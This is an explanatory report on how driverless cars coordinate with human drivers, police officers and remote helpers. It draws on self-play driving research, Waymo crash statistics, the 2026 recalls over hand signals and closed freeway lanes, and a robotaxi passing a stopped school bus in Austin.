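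In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) therefore have the car test the driver first. The car makes moves chosen to reveal the driver's style or level of attention, such as inching forward at an intersection, and estimates these from the driver's reactions. This worked significantly better than passive observation. Such moves resemble the probe in the merge example, which is useful only if the driver behind can see it and the car can still stop.

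### Learning to drive among copies

The third approach is to let a policy practise in simulated traffic. Doing this through self-play takes few resources, but as in the cooking game, the copies may develop habits that don't suit people. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, point out that copies may drive closer together than human reaction times allow, since each can rely on the others to react as it would.

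Cornelisse and Vinitsky anchor the training to recorded human driving. They first train a clone on 30 minutes of recordings. During self-play, the cars earn a reward for reaching their destinations and lose some of it when they depart from what the clone would do. If τ(a) is the probability that the clone takes action a, and π(a) is the probability that the new policy does, the penalty is proportional to:

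D(τ‖π) = Σₐ τ(a) log(τ(a)/π(a))

Suppose the clone slows down for a merging car 90% of the time and otherwise keeps its speed. With natural logarithms, D is about 0.04 for a policy that slows down 80% of the time and 1.76 for one that slows down 10% of the time. Small departures from human habits add almost no penalty, so the policy can still correct for a clone that drives badly.

The researchers tested the cars in 10,000 unfamiliar traffic scenes, first with copies and then with one car among replays of recorded human traffic:

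| Training | Collisions with copies | Collisions in recorded traffic | Goals reached in recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 8.9% | 27.3% | 67.4% |
| Self-play with the human anchor | 6.4% | 14.7% | 76.3% |
| Clone alone | 14.1% | 14.4% | 44.0% |

The anchor almost halved the collision rate in recorded traffic, to 14.7%, which is still very high. Some of those collisions were hard to avoid, because a recorded driver follows the same path whatever the new car does and may hit it from behind.

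Developers have since trained on much more simulated driving. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports that self-play across thousands of scenes produced cars that reached over 99% of their goals. *SPACeR* (2025) replaced the small clone with a large model of human driving. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues returned to a small clone but trained for the equivalent of about 63 years of driving. Their cars, trained with 30 minutes of human recordings, caused a collision in 0.7% of scenes with recorded traffic, compared with 2.1% for cars trained by self-play alone and 1.6% for cars trained mainly by imitation on 52 days of recordings.

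The anchored cars also crashed less violently. In 2.0% of the collisions they caused, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 23.3% for self-play alone. They kept larger gaps and yielded more at intersections, which made their episodes longer, at an average of 6.4 seconds compared with 3.8 for self-play alone. They also left the road more often, in 1.4% of scenes compared with 0.6%.

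Cars trained by self-play without human data had also improved a great deal. They collided in 27.3% of scenes with recorded traffic in 2024 and 2.7% in 2026, counting all collisions. The two experiments used different simulators and put the car in different positions in traffic, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, many of the earlier collisions probably resulted from a lack of practice rather than a clash of conventions. Gessler and colleagues made a similar argument about the cooking game.

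Even after practice, the anchored cars caused collisions 2.1% to 2.8% of the time in the 200 most difficult interactive scenes. A recorded driver can't react when the new car hesitates, so a replay is a poor test of whether two drivers can resolve a standoff. Cornelisse and colleagues also tested the cars with simulated drivers that follow simple rules, but not with people.

### Private rules of the road

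In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained cars by self-play, without a human anchor, on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use the policy on a real vehicle. They then staged 63 encounters in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if both kept their speed. The side road had a line where its car should give way.

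There were no crashes, but in 59% of encounters the car on the main road yielded to the one on the side road. Hiding the line changed who yielded in only one encounter. The cars had learned to take turns, but in a way unrelated to the priority a human driver would expect. One of these cars could pull out in front of a person driving on the main road and rely on them to brake.

The training included no penalty for failing to yield at a line, so the result doesn't mean self-play can't learn the rule. The researchers say it is hard to write a general test of whether a car yielded and suggest adding human driving data.

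The researchers also tested the policy in another simulator, among cars it didn't control. In some runs, the car it controlled pulled out to pass a vehicle and met another coming the other way. Both braked in time to avoid a crash, but neither had a rule for what to do next, so they stayed where they were and blocked the road.

### What the crash records show

The best evidence on driverless cars among real people comes from Waymo, because it publishes the miles its cars drive without a human driver. Its figures, updated in September 2026, cover more than 270 million miles in five metropolitan areas. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. These figures count crashes regardless of fault.

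Intersections, where drivers most often have to negotiate, account for much of the difference. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports 390 fewer injury crashes there, a reduction of 96%. That implies Waymo's cars had about 16 such crashes, compared with 406 expected for human drivers. The same figures imply a reduction of about 73% for all other injury crashes combined.

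Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, independently compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers in *Rise of the machines*. They read the reports that companies must file with the federal regulator and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

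Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers varied by city. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was about 3% higher, but that figure is based on only two crashes.

The results provide little evidence about other companies. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that these companies don't have to publish their mileage, which makes it impossible to calculate how often their cars crash. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports that Tesla's robotaxis had more accidents than human drivers during their introduction in Austin.

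### Who hits whom

Teoh and colleagues identified 64 crashes that were serious enough to include in their study and happened while a Waymo car was driving itself. The Waymo struck the other party in 11 of them. The researchers judged it the main contributor in five crashes and possibly in another five. It was stopped before 28 of the crashes (44%).

The contrast is sharpest in two-vehicle crashes where one car runs into the back of another:

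| Two-vehicle rear-end crashes | Waymo: number | Waymo: per million miles | Human drivers: per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower |
| Was hit by the vehicle behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% lower |

Other drivers rear-ended Waymo cars more than six times as often as Waymo cars rear-ended them. The ratio is high mainly because Waymo cars so rarely hit the vehicle in front, so it is not in itself a sign of erratic braking. Waymo cars were rear-ended 13 times, compared with about 22 times expected at the human rate. This estimate is rough because there were so few crashes. The 95% confidence interval runs from 65% fewer than human drivers to 3% more, so it just includes no difference.

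A car that keeps its distance can almost always avoid hitting the vehicle ahead, but it can do much less to stop the driver behind from hitting it. Sisask and colleagues found a similar limit in a simulator that gave each car a random penalty for collisions, from almost nothing to severe. When one car was reckless, the other's caution made little difference. Only about 19% of pairs included a car from the lowest tenth of the penalty range, but those pairs accounted for 49% of collisions.

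### Braking for no visible reason

Drivers often follow more closely than their reaction times allow. At 13 metres per second (about 30 miles per hour), a driver who is one second behind has a gap of 13 metres. If they take 1.5 seconds to react, they travel 19.5 metres before they start to brake, so if both cars brake equally hard to a stop, they hit the car in front. Drivers usually avoid this because they can see the red light or queue ahead and start to slow before the brake lights come on. When the car in front brakes for something that isn't there, the driver behind gets no such warning.

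Engadget describes workplace-injury records, obtained by TechCrunch, of dozens of injuries in 2025 to test drivers at Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. The injuries included sprains and whiplash from sudden stops, often for debris that wasn't there. The records are incomplete and come from cars in testing with an employee on board, so they can't show how often robotaxis in public service brake this way, or how often another car hits them as a result.

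Better sensing can fix phantom braking, which starts with a sensing error, but not the problem that arises when a car correctly detects a person at the kerb and brakes hard in case they step out. The driver behind may see the same person and not expect the car to brake. Slowing earlier and more gently would give that driver time to adjust.

Crash reports rarely separate these cases. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after a passing car hit them, according to tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. Showing whether poor coordination contributed would probably require the machine's own recordings, as it would when a robot arm hits a worker.

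### What a crash rate can't measure

Suppose a driverless car has to negotiate with another driver once per mile, and 1% of the time it does so badly that both sit waiting. Over a million miles that makes 10,000 standoffs, and nobody would report them. At Waymo's rate, there would be between one and two reportable crashes over the same distance. A fleet's crash rate could therefore fall by half even if its standoffs doubled.

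The crash data do not cover highway merges. Waymo's cars did not drive on freeways without a human driver during the years that Teoh and colleagues studied, and Waymo compares its own crash rates with those of human drivers on surface streets. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that by late November 2026 the company had withdrawn its cars from freeways after several entered closed lanes.

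The comparison with human drivers has weaknesses too. People fail to report about half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries. Waymo adjusts its human benchmark for this, while Teoh and colleagues had to use short, often partly redacted descriptions to judge which robotaxi crashes a person would have reported. Nearly half of the Waymos in those crashes were empty, which reduces the number of people who could be hurt. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Some critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) argue that comparing a car full of sensors with the average car mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking.

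None of these objections seems large enough to overturn the finding that Waymo's cars crash less where they operate. The objections matter more when someone uses crash rates to measure teamwork.

### Who pays for caution

One reading of the record is that caution is enough. A car that leaves large gaps, watches in every direction and gives way when in doubt doesn't need to predict people very well. It sometimes loses a few seconds but avoids most of the crashes that would have injured someone. If it had often misread other drivers at intersections, it probably would not have had 96% fewer injury crashes there.

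The other reading is that part of the loss falls on people who don't appear in the statistics. In the merge example, waiting lost 0.2 points, but that counted only the car's own delay. If five drivers are stuck behind it and each loses as much, the total is 1.2 points, and the threshold for going falls from 94.3% to 89.5%. In the city where 90% of drivers yield, waiting is then slightly worse than going, even if the 20 points lost in a crash already include the harm to everyone involved. A developer who counts only the car's own delay will make the car wait too often.

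Delay can also create risk when an impatient driver pulls out to pass a robotaxi. If that driver hits a third car after the robotaxi has left, the robotaxi's operator may never know. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Infobae that aggregate safety figures can understate unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. City officials reluctant to allow Waymo have also cited traffic disruption.

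Both readings can be true, because the crash record measures injuries and the complaint is mainly about delay. To find out how much delay the cars cause, researchers could film robotaxis and human drivers at the same junctions. They would need to compare how long each waits when it could go, how often the driver behind brakes hard, and how often somebody overtakes.

There is little good evidence of standoffs between driverless cars. The clearest case is the 2025 power cut in San Francisco, when some waiting Waymos blocked others. Teoh and colleagues also mention two minor sideswipes between cars from Cruise, a former Waymo competitor, in April and May 2023, which shows that two cars from the same developer can still collide. In Wuhan, at least 100 robotaxis stopped in the road, but Engadget attributes this to a system malfunction, so it isn't evidence of a standoff.

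Most drivers stuck behind a hesitant robotaxi can wait or go around it, but a police officer trying to clear a junction needs it to follow instructions.

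## Driverless taxis and the people who direct traffic

An officer directing traffic by hand usually manages several streets at once. They hold up a palm to stop one street, turn away to wave the next one through, and come back to the first perhaps a minute later. This works because the drivers on the first street know without being told that the signal still applies, so they stay stopped even if they can no longer see the officer.

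On May 8, 2026, a Waymo car stopped for an officer's signal, lost sight of the officer and drove into the junction.

### The crash of May 8

Waymo described the crash in recall 26E087, which it filed with NHTSA on November 19. According to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, police were directing traffic by hand at an intersection. An officer signalled the approaching car to stop, and it halted at the stop line. Cross traffic then passed between them and hid the officer from view. When the intersection looked clear, the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

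The car evidently recognised the gesture, since it stopped for it, and the error came afterwards. TecnoAndroid and AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* both attribute the error to the software keeping no memory of the gesture once the officer was out of sight. That is the most likely explanation, but the software may instead have stored the order and deleted it too early, for instance after a fixed number of seconds.

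There are two simple ways to program a response to hand signals. Let z be the signal the car sees at a given moment and o the order it acts on. The first program reads each view afresh, so o is always equal to z. If the cameras show only the side of a truck, z is empty, and the car goes back to the ordinary rules for a stop line, under which it may go when the way is clear. The second program changes o only when the car sees a new signal, and otherwise keeps the old value. The programs differ only when there is nothing to see:

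| Moment | What the car sees | Order if read afresh | Order if stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car approaches | Officer signalling stop | Stop | Stop |
| Cross traffic passes | Sides of vehicles | None | Stop |
| The junction looks clear | No signal | None, so the car may go | Stop |
| The officer releases the street | Officer waving the car on | Go | Go |

The first program treats the absence of a signal as permission, but an officer who gives no new signal means nearly the opposite, that drivers should keep doing what they were already doing.

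The passing traffic also suggested that the car's own street was still on hold, since the officer had probably let that traffic through. The officer may well have been able to see the vehicle behind the obstruction, which the car could not. This is partly why drivers obey an officer even when the road looks empty. A program that drops the order when its view is blocked loses the officer's help when that help is most useful.

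The crash looks mainly like a coordination failure. The officer relied on the convention that an order lasts until somebody withdraws it, and the car did not follow that convention. A human driver with the same blocked view would normally have stayed put. A camera high enough to see over the traffic would have kept the officer in view and might have prevented this crash, but no set of cameras can see around everything.

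### When a stored order should end

A car that stores an officer's orders also has to discard them when they no longer apply. This is easy when the officer who stopped the car waves it on. But the officer may hand over to a colleague, or the traffic lights may start working again and the officer may walk off while a bus blocks the car's view. A car that misses the change could sit at the line indefinitely. It would hold up the drivers behind it, as Waymos did when they waited at dark signals in San Francisco.

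A timer would not solve this. An officer might hold each street for 40 seconds on average and be equally likely to release it at any moment. If the car loses sight of the officer for T seconds, the probability that the officer has released its street is then 1 − e^(−T/40), which is 12% after five seconds and 63% after forty. To be 94% sure, the threshold in the merging example, the car would have to wait almost two minutes.

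Other drivers provide quicker evidence. Suppose the driver in the next lane sets off promptly 90% of the time when an officer releases the street, but only 2% of the time without a release. If that driver moves after the officer has been hidden for five seconds, the probability of a release rises from 12% to about 86%. This is still too low for the car to cross the junction, but it might justify creeping forward to get a better view. If cross traffic keeps flowing, a release is less likely.

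The software also has to link each order to the person who gave it and the traffic it applies to. A palm raised to the left-hand lane may not apply to the right-hand one. It also has to recognize an officer who walks behind a van and comes out on the other side. If it treats them as someone new, it loses track of the orders they have already given.

The taxi then has to decide whom to obey. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if somebody who isn't a police officer waves it through a red light. Stopping for a person with no authority usually wastes a little time, but driving through a red light for one could kill someone. A cautious designer might therefore let almost anybody stop the car, but make it check for a uniform, or for other traffic obeying the same person, before it drives through a red light. But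 a stranger could then trap a passenger by standing in the road with a hand up.

An officer's instructions can also conflict with limits on what the car may do. Hogan's other example is a diversion onto a highway where the robotaxi isn't allowed to drive. A human driver with a similar problem would roll down the window and explain. An officer who sees a driverless car fail to follow a clear instruction has no way of knowing that the car recognized it but can't comply.

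### The hand-signal update

Waymo began sending a software update to its cars in mid-September, more than four months after the crash, TecnoAndroid reports. It finished on November 6, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. In the United States, a recall is a formal notice that a product has a safety defect and that its maker will fix it. The maker can send a software fix over the air. Waymo's recall covers its whole US fleet of 4,488 vehicles, but every car already had the update when the company filed the recall, and none had to leave the road.

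The last car was updated 182 days after the crash. A simple rule such as "stay until waved on" would have been quicker to write, but it could have left cars standing at junctions after the officer had gone. AutoSpies attributes the late filing partly to discussions between NHTSA and Waymo about how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control, which suggests that the right behaviour wasn't obvious to either organisation.

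Waymo says the update is meant to improve how its cars respond to manual commands at intersections. A tester could check this by having officers who played no part in the car's training signal it to stop, then blocking its view of them for two seconds, ten seconds or a minute. In some trials the officer would signal traffic to go while hidden, and in others they would not. The tester would need to count both how often the car sets off too early and how often it fails to set off at all, because a developer could easily improve either figure by making the other worse.

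### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's other recall of November 19, 26E086, concerns cars that drove into closed freeway lanes. Eight such incidents occurred between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. The company had already recalled 3,871 cars in June after similar incidents, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's explanation of what went wrong.

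In Phoenix, one car on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. The software did not recognise the signs. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

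The second cause is the way the car's planner weighs its options, which is easy to mistake for a failure to detect objects. A planner typically gives each possible path a penalty for everything undesirable about it and takes the path with the lowest total. If squeezing in behind a merging truck has a penalty of 8 and crossing a line of cones has a penalty of 5, the car will cross the cones even though it has detected every one of them. Raising the penalty for cones to 50 would stop this, but the penalty can't be unlimited, because if a truck swerves into the car's lane, an empty space behind the cones may be the safest place to go.

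In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, passenger Elliot Slade describes a trip in May. The lanes ahead were merging, and there were construction signs, lights and police in the distance. The car sped up, and police chased it through the construction zone until it left the highway for a residential neighbourhood.

Waymo restricted freeway driving on May 19 and began installing new software on June 16. The update helped cars recognize construction zones and gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards. It also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone, and respond better to emergency vehicles there. Freeway trips resumed on June 25, and by June 29 every car capable of driverless operation had the software.

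Cars were entering closed lanes again by October. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo released another update on November 6 to keep cars away from closed lanes. Three days after this second round of updates, three cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones. The June recall covered only fifth-generation cars, while the November one covers the sixth generation too, so the two sets of incidents may not have the same causes.

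None of the 11 incidents caused a collision or an injury, according to Waymo. With so few incidents, this rules out only a very high risk of collision. If each entry into a closed lane had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, there would still be about a 5% chance of 11 entries without one. The record also doesn't include how many closed lanes the cars passed correctly, so we can't work out from it how often they make this mistake.

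In the week before the recalls, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways without waiting for a collision. It called the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars had repeatedly entered zones with workers and equipment in them. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that the DMV cited three entries into construction zones in Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and an attempt to get around a highway patrol car.

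Waymo suspended freeway trips in the rest of the country on Wednesday, November 18, but continued to operate on city streets. While it works on a permanent remedy, it is protecting road workers by keeping its cars off freeways, much as a factory protects new workers with a fence.

Waymo calls the two recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach" and cites its cars' record of reducing crashes. Its low crash rate on surface streets is good evidence that the cars rarely hit people there. But that rate does not resolve the DMV's complaint, which was about workers on freeways who happened not to be in the cars' path.

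### A gap that isn't an invitation

The highway patrol car that the DMV mentioned was running a traffic break. When there is debris on a California freeway, or a crash just round a bend, a patrol car joins the traffic with its lights on and weaves slowly from one side of the road to the other. The drivers behind slow down and stay back, which leaves an empty stretch of road where crews can work. Hogan, who had never heard of a traffic break before moving to California, was confused by the first one but stayed behind the patrol car.

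Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a traffic break on Interstate 280 on November 6, when officers had closed lanes to clear debris. A Waymo approached the line of stopped traffic, edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated. An officer swerved into the opening, and the Waymo returned to its place in the queue. Rivers adds that the Waymo drove briefly on the shoulder.

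The officers were keeping the road beyond their patrol cars clear, which made it the emptiest road in sight for planning software that searches for free space. The car needed to work out what the officers were trying to do. Sharper cameras wouldn't have helped, since the patrol cars were right in front of it with their lights on.

A partner model could help a robotaxi work out what a patrol car with flashing lights is doing. The car may be hurrying to an emergency, in which case drivers should let it through, or it may be holding traffic back in a traffic break. Suppose that only one in fifty such cars is running a traffic break, and that a patrol car weaves across all the lanes in 90% of traffic breaks and only 1% of other cases. If the robotaxi sees the weaving, the probability of a traffic break rises from 2% to about 65%. Suppose also that all the other drivers stay behind despite the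 open road in 95% of traffic breaks and 10% of other cases. If the robotaxi sees this too, the probability rises to about 95%. A system that had never seen a traffic break could not use these exact figures, but it could still treat the behaviour of fifty experienced drivers as a reason not to pass.

Hogan has seen a single trooper control six lanes with one car, which is possible only because practically every driver cooperates. A car that slips past could hit a worker who has walked into the road thinking it was empty, so it isn't good enough for a driverless taxi to respond correctly to most traffic breaks.

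The incidents of 2026 can be sorted roughly as follows:

| Date | What happened | Probable failure |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six cars passed ramp-closure signs in Phoenix | Did not recognise the closure |
| May 8 | A car moved off after losing sight of an officer | Misread a human convention |
| May 18 | Seven cars drove between cones in the Bay Area | Did not recognise the closure, or gave it too little weight |
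| October 1 to November 6 | Eight closed-lane incidents | Mostly did not recognise or avoid the closure |
| November 6 | A car tried to pass a traffic break | Misread a human convention |
| November 9 | Three cars entered lanes closed with cones | Did not recognise or avoid the closure |

The eight incidents in the fourth row may include the traffic break. Cones are also a convention, but their meaning is written down and doesn't change from one road crew to the next. More examples of cones in odd arrangements should help a car recognise them. More examples are less likely to help with officers, because officers improvise.

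Hogan expects developers to deal with such situations one at a time, as human drivers do. The fleet has an advantage over them because a lesson from one car can reach all 4,488. But a car still has to meet each new situation before the fleet can learn from it, and on May 8 that ended in a crash. Simulated practice with copies of the car would not have helped much unless the designers had added traffic officers, because the copies would not give hand signals.

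### Emergency scenes

On July 8, 2026, NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison wrote to driverless-car developers about what he called a clear pattern of interference with emergency crews. NHTSA (2026) had recorded several cases in which cars drove into emergency scenes or blocked ambulances and firefighters. Other cars had failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or cones.

The letter describes all of these as one defect, an inability to "detect and appropriately respond", but a developer would have to fix them separately. A car that drives past flares into a crash scene has probably failed to recognise the scene, but a car that stops in front of an ambulance may have recognised it and stopped because its software does that whenever it is unsure.

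The Waymo that blocked emergency crews after the Austin shooting on March 1 might have left them room to pass if it had stopped in a different place. A car nearly five metres long, standing across a seven-metre street, leaves a gap of little more than two metres, too narrow for most ambulances. Parked along the kerb, the same car would leave about five metres. A human driver would probably have backed up or driven onto the pavement, guided by the ambulance driver's gestures or horn. A driverless car has to find such a manoeuvre itself, and perhaps break a rule it normally follows. The Austin car did not, and moving it took a police officer away from the shooting.

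Morrison rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases. As an illustration, if a car meets one on average every 50,000 miles, an ordinary driver sees one every few years, but a fleet that drives two million miles a week meets about forty a week. A developer who considers only a single car might be tempted to leave the problem for later.

The letter called on developers to focus their resources on the problem immediately. NHTSA would schedule meetings with them by the end of July to hear their solutions, and would use its enforcement powers against those that did not deal with significant safety concerns. The letter did not set a deadline for the cars to improve or a test they had to pass. In *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, published with the letter, NHTSA said it had started to draft its first major safety guidance for these developers since 2017 and was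 starting work on national performance standards for driverless cars.

Waymo's hand-signal update began about six weeks after the end of July. The letter may have led to the discussions between NHTSA and Waymo about manual traffic control, but the crash that led to the recall happened two months before the letter, so Waymo may already have been working on the update.

A national standard will be difficult to write. US law requires vehicle safety standards to be objective, which in practice means that different testers must get the same result. A test using a mechanical dummy that always raises its arm at the same angle would meet that requirement. But developers could tune their cars to the dummy, and the cars might do no better with a tired officer who signals with a torch in the rain. Tests based on the lever game and Hanabi have the same weakness when an agent plays only with its usual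 partner. A better standard might use many recordings of officers and keep some of them secret from developers.

### An officer facing an empty driver's seat

Officers and firefighters also have to work with an unfamiliar partner. With a human driver, they can make eye contact, shout, or knock on the window, and they can usually tell from the driver's face whether he or she has understood. These methods don't work when the driver's seat is empty, so an officer who has stopped a driverless car can't easily tell whether it is waiting for a signal, has broken down, or is about to move off.

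Officers may also rely on habits that suit human drivers, such as turning away from traffic they have stopped, which is safe if the drivers wait. An officer who doubts that a robotaxi will wait has to keep watching it or stand in front of it, which leaves less attention for the other streets. Although it won't appear in crash reports, this loss of attention may be the most common problem caused by vehicles that coordinate poorly with officers.

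Since 2018, California has required any company that wants to run driverless cars to give police and fire services a plan for dealing with them. The plan must explain how to reach a person at the company whenever the cars are operating, how to get a car safely off the road and how to recognise whether it is driving itself. It must also explain whether someone can switch self-driving off and, if so, how to make sure it stays off. Firefighters need to know this before leaning into a stationary robotaxi, because it could otherwise set off again.

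A guide like this helps only if the officer on the scene has read it and remembers it. The instructions also differ between companies. An officer who has learned to get into a Waymo and drive it away, as one did in Austin, can't do the same with a Zoox robotaxi, which has no steering wheel. Factories had a similar problem when each maker's robots came with their own control system, and a common interface helped. A common interface for emergency crews could be as simple as one phone number for every fleet and the same switch in the same place on every car.

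California moved in this direction with rules that took effect in July 2026. Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, and their cars must have a two-way voice link so that an officer beside the car can speak to an employee. Emergency officials can also send a company an electronic message that marks out an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. If a car breaks a traffic law, police can send the company a notice of noncompliance, because there is no driver to ticket.

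These time limits give a company little time to act, but a car can travel far before they expire. At 13 metres per second (about 30 miles per hour), it covers 390 metres in 30 seconds and more than 1.5 kilometres in two minutes. If officials marked out an area 500 metres across, a car just outside it could reach the middle before receiving an instruction. The message is therefore most useful at a fire or a police cordon that will last for hours. In the first minutes, when ambulances are arriving from several directions, the cars still have to recognise the scene by themselves.

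A phone call answered in 30 seconds would have come too late on May 8, when the car at first did what the officer wanted but then stopped doing so. The officers at the traffic break on Interstate 280 had only moments to react. Potter reports that the highway patrol had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident, and the officers used their cars to close the gap.

Electronic warnings could help with planned operations such as traffic breaks. If dispatchers notified robotaxi companies whenever a break began, the cars would not have to infer it from a weaving patrol car. But this would work only where every police force sent the warnings and every company acted on them. Somebody would also have to check that each message was genuine, since a false one could clear robotaxis out of a whole district. Road crews, school staff and bystanders at a crash also direct traffic, and most of them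 will never have access to such a system, so cars will still need to understand hand signals.

If an emergency blocks several streets and many cars need help at once, police calls over the phone line and the voice link could also back up, as requests from cars did during San Francisco's power cut. When an officer does get through, the employee who answers may be many miles away and has to judge the scene largely from the car's cameras.

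## School buses and the remote worker who answers the car's questions

On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car with nobody on board stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, and sent a question about it to a remote worker in Novi, Michigan. The worker gave the wrong answer, and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding.

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The stop arm is a small stop sign that swings out from the side of the bus. Drivers have to wait until the signals end because a child may be about to cross the road.

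### A correct stop and a wrong answer

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used video to reconstruct the event. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the bus had stopped at about 7:55 a.m. in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through lanes each way. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. The weather was clear.

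The Waymo, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent the worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" and a fourth car went by, in the lane to the Waymo's right. The worker answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed. There was no crash.

Although the worker presumably knew what a school bus looks like, the car and the worker together did worse than the car would have done by staying stopped, as the law required. They were a team in the National Academies' sense because each had its own role and depended on the other. Waymo had written the question, set the standards for the worker's training and decided how much weight the answer would carry. Its procedure let one person's mistake override the car's correct stop, so this was not only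 a driving error.

The NTSB has not determined the probable cause or explained why the worker said no. The wording of the question may have contributed. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, or that it was a school bus with its signals off. The worker was also answering a factual question, although the answer served as permission to go. A worker who read "if you answer no, the car will pass the bus" might have looked again.

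The other drivers may have misled the car or the worker too. Following other drivers can help when a police officer is hidden from view, but the four who passed the bus before the worker answered were all breaking the law.

### Advice and remote driving

The worker was a remote helper, someone who answers an autonomous machine's questions or steers it from a distance. Companies distinguish remote assistance, in which the helper gives information or advice and the car's software does the driving, from remote driving, in which a person controls the steering and speed. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, does not allow remote driving. The document was one of seven companies' replies to Edward Markey, a US senator who was investigating the use of remote helpers.

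Tesla's reply describes remote driving as a last resort. A helper can take control only when the car is stationary or barely moving, and can then drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained helper prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

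In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman argues that Waymo's helpers are drivers "in a very real sense", though not full remote operators. The Austin event supports part of this view, because the worker's one-word answer determined whether the car moved, even though the worker never controlled the steering or the brakes.

The distinction still matters for safety. A person steering a moving car needs to see the road with almost no delay, while a helper advising a stationary car can take several seconds, provided the car does nothing dangerous in the meantime.

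### From question to answer

Waymo's software sends a request to a remote helper when a situation is ambiguous and more context might help. A dispatch system passes the request to an available helper with the right certification. Helpers don't watch the cars continuously. According to Waymo's reply to Markey, the software may send a request even when it could confidently proceed, so a request doesn't prove that the software was very uncertain.

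According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the helper can see live feeds from the exterior cameras and a 3D view of what the software has detected, and rewind the recording. Some requests need only a yes or no. At a construction site, the helper may tell the car which lane the cones close, direct it to use a particular lane, or draw a path for it to consider.

The car remains in control while it waits, and it usually resolves the question before anyone answers. If advice arrives, the software checks it against current conditions and can reject it. In one of Waymo's examples, a car waited to follow a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. The helper then returns to a pool and may next help a car in another city.

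Both the signal and the helper can add delay. The signal takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and a helper in the US, and about 250 milliseconds if the helper is abroad. A car moving at 13 metres per second covers about 2 metres in the shorter time and 3.3 metres in the longer. The helper takes far longer to look at the scene and respond, and the wait is longer still if all the helpers are busy.

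Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 helpers were on duty at any given time for 3,000 cars in February 2026. If each answer took 20 seconds and every helper could handle every request, they could answer 210 requests a minute. If 300 cars asked at once, the last would wait almost a minute and a half. The San Francisco power cut caused this kind of backlog.

It is harder to measure whether a helper's view is too narrow. The helper joins partway through an event and may look only at what the question mentions. Rewinding to see what happened earlier takes time, and Waymo judges its helpers partly on how quickly they handle requests. It also judges them on correctness, but a helper who quickly answers easy-looking questions can do well on both measures until a case like the Austin bus occurs.

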